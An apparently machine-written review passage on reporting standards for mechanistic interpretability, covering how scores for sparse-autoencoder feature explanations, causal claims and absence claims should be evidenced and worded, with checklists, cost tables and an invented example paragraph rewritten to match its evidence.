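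A score can be stable because every run contains the same flaw, and a proposal by Chen addresses this. A paper would report each score beside the best result that a simple rule can achieve on the same items without the explanation or the text. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

score(f, e) > max score(g) ≥ score(f, e′)

Here f is the scorer, e the real explanation, e′ another component's explanation, and g any rule from a set the researchers chose beforehand. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs fail this condition, because a rule about marked tokens beats the scorers. The explanations may still be good, but the score alone can't show that they mattered.

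### Rules for causal claims

Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect states the assumptions under which its data would establish it. They ask a paper on a model's internals to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only an association;
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
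- for each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what changes without it, or a statement of what finding would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For a claim about an SAE feature, they list four assumptions: the SAE has found the model's real units, the features don't split into simpler ones, each feature has a single meaning, and together the features include everything that matters causally. Steering a feature doesn't test any of these assumptions.

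In a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, as Lin and Liu describe it, patching the direction that seemed to carry a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. A paper with only the first experiment would have attributed the effect to the wrong cause, or at least to one that was too specific.

The proposal is less demanding than its abstract suggests. The abstract calls for authors to stress-test at least one assumption, but the detailed protocol also accepts a sentence about what would count against that assumption, so a paper can comply without running any test. This makes the norm easy to adopt, but readers still have to check which option the authors chose.

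In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use three levels from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match the verbs in a paper's claims to its evidence.

| Level | Question | Typical methods | Verbs at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Does A go with B? | probes, recording when a feature fires | "activates on", "predicts", "correlates with" |
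| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | ablation, steering, patching | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | causal scrubbing, tests of necessity | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim needs evidence from its own level or a higher one. Detection, fuzzing and simulation are observational tests, so a good score supports the claim that the description predicts when the feature activates on new text, but not that the feature is, for example, the model's concept of deception.

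In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 claims used wording from a higher level than the method reached. Most of these claims used words such as "encodes" to describe an intervention. The estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight, but flagged only 41.9% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. The study also reads verbs literally, although many researchers write "encodes" as shorthand for "lets a probe predict". Joshi and colleagues therefore present the figure as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

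Their checklist has seven items: what the authors measured, the level of the method, the level of the claim, whether the method reaches that level, which alternatives remain, what the authors varied to test robustness, and which models and data the claim covers. It contradicts the study's codebook in two places. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, while the codebook puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level. The checklist also lists swapping activations between inputs as counterfactual evidence, while the codebook classes it as an intervention. An author who followed the checklist could therefore write "encodes" based on a probe, which counted as a gap of two levels in the pilot study. It is safer to follow the codebook or avoid the word.

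The three levels also don't separate the input claim ("this feature fires on X") from the exclusivity claim ("it fires only on X"), since both are observations.

### Audits, general checklists and conference rules

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers develop guidelines together on a shared platform, where they would also post replications, criticisms and negative results. It is motivated by two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism, until another paper found that each was partly right. Several of its draft guidelines apply directly to explanations. Authors should evaluate random samples or complete data and report the negative cases, run the method on random models, check how often a feature misses its concept, and test whether the feature reappears when the SAE is retrained.

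Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. In an invented example from their paper, an auditor examines a study of a model that flags heart attacks from short descriptions of symptoms. The auditor finds no problems with the code, the data, the altered prompts or a small reproduction. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditor compares the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that looked important have no effect or the opposite effect. A checklist with no question about the metric would have passed this study. Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and only one consideration among many.

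Other fields have checklists for research that uses language models, and an explanation pipeline uses at least one. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural sciences reprinted in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), asks what the researchers used language models for. It lists evaluation as one possible use and notes that later items may need a separate answer for each use. For a pipeline, this would mean separate entries for the explainer and the scorer. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for political and social scientists, asks for the exact models, the dates of the calls, the mode of access, the settings and the prompts. It also asks for a summary of the other models and prompts the researchers tried, which would show whether they had tuned a prompt until the scores looked good.

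Longer reporting lists help a paper describe the language models its pipeline uses as instruments, but the paper still needs to describe the feature, the SAE and the test texts. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations and tags items that apply only to some studies, such as those with agents. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes TRIPOD-LLM, a health-care guideline with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, including how people took part in the evaluation.

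Reporting of this kind seems to be voluntary. Lin and Liu ask the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their protocol to existing submission checklists, which implies that it wasn't part of them in May 2026. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. No proposal names a conference or journal that requires its fields. This evidence is indirect, and a venue may have a rule that the proposals don't mention. Some venues already have checklists that could include such rules. The computational linguistics conference ACL, for example, published a checklist alongside the paper by Lan and colleagues.

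### Evidence and wording for six uses

The table lists the minimum evidence a paper should report for six common uses of an explanation, with example wording for the invented leak feature. The last column names the published proposal behind each requirement, if there is one. "Inferred" marks requirements that follow from the experiments described in earlier sections but that no published checklist states in this form.

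| Use | Least evidence | Controls | Wording the evidence allows | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name in a figure | the examples behind the label, and the model that wrote it | a few random activations beside the strongest ones | "labelled 'leaks' by the explainer; label not tested" | inferred |
| "It fires on X" | the share of new texts about X that activate it | similar texts without X; the rate on random texts | "fired on 83 of 100 new texts about leaks" | missed cases: Lan and colleagues; rest inferred |
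| "It fires only on X" | the share of its activations, sampled at all levels, that fit X | silent texts mixed in, so that judges don't know which are which; a shuffled explanation | "88 of 100 sampled activations concerned leaks" | shuffled explanation: Chen; rest inferred |
| "SAE A is more interpretable than SAE B" | the same pipeline and test for both, several draws, and an interval for the difference | simple rules and shuffled explanations; a second explainer and scorer; more than one training run | "A scored 0.03 higher than B on detection with this pipeline" | draws and stability: van der Ben and colleagues; rules and shuffling: Chen; rest inferred |
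| "The model uses it to do Y" | a change in Y when researchers alter the feature within its natural range, on ordinary prompts | other features with matched activations; unrelated tasks; stated assumptions | "setting it to zero lowered accuracy on Y by 6 points on these prompts" | intervention: Joshi and colleagues; assumptions: Lin and Liu; matching inferred |
| "The model has no feature for Z" | a search of all activations on texts with and without Z, in more than one SAE | the same search for concepts known to have a feature; a probe on the model's activations | "this search found no feature for Z in these SAEs" | caution about null results: Lin and Liu; rest inferred |

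A name in a figure needs the least evidence because using it need not imply anything about new text, but it can still influence readers. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people looked at charts that explain a model's decisions. Adding text written by a language model raised their perceived understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The study did not measure actual understanding. A feature's label is shorter and has a different audience, but it may well have a similar effect, so the caption should say that the label has not been tested.

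A single detection score mixes the evidence for "fires on X" and "fires only on X", so a paper should report a separate share for each claim, with its sample size. If a feature fires on 83 of 100 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%. That interval is narrow enough for most purposes, but too wide for choosing between labels that score 83% and 86%.

When a paper compares SAEs, its confidence interval must include the sources of variation relevant to its claim. An interval computed by resampling features leaves out variation between training runs. With only one run per design, authors can therefore report that SAE A scored higher than SAE B, but not that A's design is better.

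A paper that claims a model uses a feature to produce a behavior should report that changing the feature's activation within its natural range affects that behavior. This result shows only that the feature contributes to the behavior on the tested prompts, not that the feature is necessary for it.

A claim of absence is the easiest to get wrong, because a search can find nothing even when the feature exists. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE's labels for "phishing" and finds nothing. To estimate how often the search misses features, the researcher could run it on 20 concepts that are known to have one. If it finds 14 of them, it misses about 30%, and the empty result for phishing is weak evidence of absence. Searching the activations avoids the problem of bad labels but still covers only what the SAE has captured. If a probe can detect phishing in the model's activations, they contain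 the information, whether or not any single feature represents it. Similarly, Lin and Liu note that when an ablation has no effect, the concept may be spread over many components.

### Details that apply to every use

Papers should print the explainer's and scorer's prompts in full, with the exact model identifiers and the dates of the calls. A name like "GPT-4o mini" or "Gemini Flash" may not identify the version used if the provider updates the model under the same name.

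The texts used to score an explanation should not include those used to write it. If the authors generated several explanations and kept the best, they need a separate set of texts for the final score. When the corpus contains near-duplicates, splitting by document is safer than splitting by excerpt.

The scorer should be a different model from the explainer, preferably from another developer. Swapping the roles of two models, as Delisle and Tan did, is better still. If only one model is available, a small check by human raters can show whether its scores are reasonable. The paper should then report how often the raters agreed with each other and with the model.

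A paper should also report how the authors chose their features. A hand-picked feature supports claims only about itself, so claims about a typical feature need a random sample. For a hand-picked feature, the paper should give the number of candidates and the reason for the choice. One sentence is enough, such as "We chose this feature from 14 matches because its examples looked clearest." Readers then know to expect less clear examples from the other 13.

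When a paper reports an average explanation score, it should include the failed explanations. Suppose a pipeline explains 1,000 features, drops 400 because they rarely fire or get a poor label, and reports a mean score of 0.85 for the rest. If the dropped features would have scored 0.55, the mean for all 1,000 is 0.73. Features that fire too rarely to be tested have no score, so the paper should report the number of them separately.

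A paper should treat labels from a public database as it would new ones. It should give the date of access, the explainer and prompt behind each label, and a fresh test of any label that supports a conclusion. Stored scores can also differ from those readers would calculate. Chen found that Neuronpedia's displayed score differed from the recomputed score for 112 of 1,001 stored runs, though the averages were close, at 0.845 and 0.838.

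A paper should release the data behind each feature's score: the label, the texts with their activations, the scorer's answers, and exactly what the scorer was shown. Chen could find the cues in Neuronpedia's tests because the site stores the texts and the scorers' answers, but had to reconstruct the marks. Storing them would have taken only a few extra numbers per text.

### One results paragraph, rewritten

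The paragraph below is invented, but each of its sentences has the form of a common overclaim.

> Feature 4127 encodes leaking confidential information (interpretability score 0.93). It activates whenever a text discusses a leak. Amplifying it makes the model reveal secrets, which shows that the model uses this feature to determine what to keep confidential. The SAE has no feature for phishing, so the model does not represent it.

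Now suppose the researchers run the missing tests. With the following results, also invented, they could write:

> We searched the labels of an SAE with 65,000 features for "leak", "secret" and "confidential". We chose feature 4127 from 14 matches because its top examples looked clearest, and Appendix C covers the other 13. Llama 3.1 70B labelled it "something getting out of where it should stay, such as a liquid or a secret", based on 40 excerpts from all activation levels. On new web text, the feature fired on 71 of 100 passages about leaked information, 64 of 100 about leaking liquids and 9 of 100 about official announcements. Two raters read 200 passages that activate the feature, mixed with 200 random ones. They judged that the label fitted 148 of the activating passages, 95 of which concerned liquids, and 3 of the random ones. On 500 prompts about leaked documents, setting the feature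 to zero lowered the probability of the correct next word by 0.04 on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06). Removing other features with similar activations lowered it by 0.01. When told to keep a password secret, the model revealed it in 29 of 200 conversations without intervention, 31 of 200 with the feature at zero and 33 of 200 with the feature at its highest natural activation. These differences could easily be due to chance, though increases of 8 or 9 percentage points remain possible. No label in the SAE mentions phishing, but we did not search for such a feature in any other way.

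The original score of 0.93 could be correct. If it came from a detection test that used random texts as the non-activating examples, a label about confidential information might score well on the activating texts the test happened to include. In the sample of 200 activations, most of those that fit the new label are about liquids, so the original label missed the larger part of what the feature responds to. The official announcements are a harder control than random text because they are also about information becoming public.

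The claim "Activates whenever a text discusses a leak" has been replaced by two measured rates, both well below 100%. The claim about secrets has changed most. The feature does affect how the model continues a sentence about leaked documents, and the comparison with similar features supports this, but the password test provides no evidence that the feature affects whether the model keeps a secret. The original claim probably came from seeing the model write about secrets when the feature was amplified, and taking this for a willingness to reveal them. The sentence about phishing now describes the search instead of the model.

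The new version is several times as long, which is a problem in a paper with a page limit, but most of it could go in an appendix. The main text would then need only a sentence or two: "Feature 4127 fires on most passages about leaks, whether of liquids or information. Removing it makes the model slightly worse at continuing text about leaked documents." This is shorter than the original paragraph, and the tests support everything in it.

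### How much to ask of exploratory work

Some researchers object that such demands would slow a young field. Exploration means looking at many features quickly, and most findings will not deserve a full set of tests. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can start as drafts and improve with use. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist should not discourage exploratory work, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one with weak evidence. Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe their results without causal language.

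The objection has more force for some demands than for others, because their costs differ so much.

| Demand | Approximate cost | Reasonable for exploratory work? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, versions, how features were chosen | an hour or two of writing | yes |
| Release of per-feature data | some storage and tidying | yes |
| Shuffled explanations | $7 per thousand features for fuzzing | yes, if the paper reports scores |
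| Five draws | $35 per thousand features | yes, if the paper ranks features |
| Human ratings | about $2 per explanation in a study of vision neurons | only for features that matter to the argument |
| Interventions with matched comparisons | computing time and careful design | only for claims about effects |
| Several SAE training runs | several times the original training cost | only for claims about SAE designs |

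The dollar figures for fuzzing use Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for Llama 3.1 70B, and the figure for human ratings comes from the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Current prices will differ, but shuffled explanations and repeated draws will probably still cost much less than training an SAE.

Exploratory work can skip most of the tests if something else later confirms the finding. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the hint about Russian by finding the faulty training examples, so scoring those explanations would have added little. An auditor who reports that a model has no feature for deception needs those tests, because if the report is wrong, nothing is likely to correct it before someone relies on it.

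Papers should word labels carefully even when the tests are optional, because other researchers may reuse a label after forgetting that the original paper was exploratory. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, wording stronger than the evidence supported was equally common in the abstracts and the rest of the papers (53% in both), and many readers see only the abstract. Writing "a feature that fires on stories about deception" instead of "the deception feature" adds five words and requires no computation.

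Requiring expensive experiments can also favour large laboratories. A university group may be unable to train the same SAE three times, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing becomes prohibitive on the largest models, even for those with access to them. In both cases, researchers can limit their claim to the SAE they trained or the features they tested. If reviewers accepted that narrower claim as publishable, researchers would have much less reason to overclaim.
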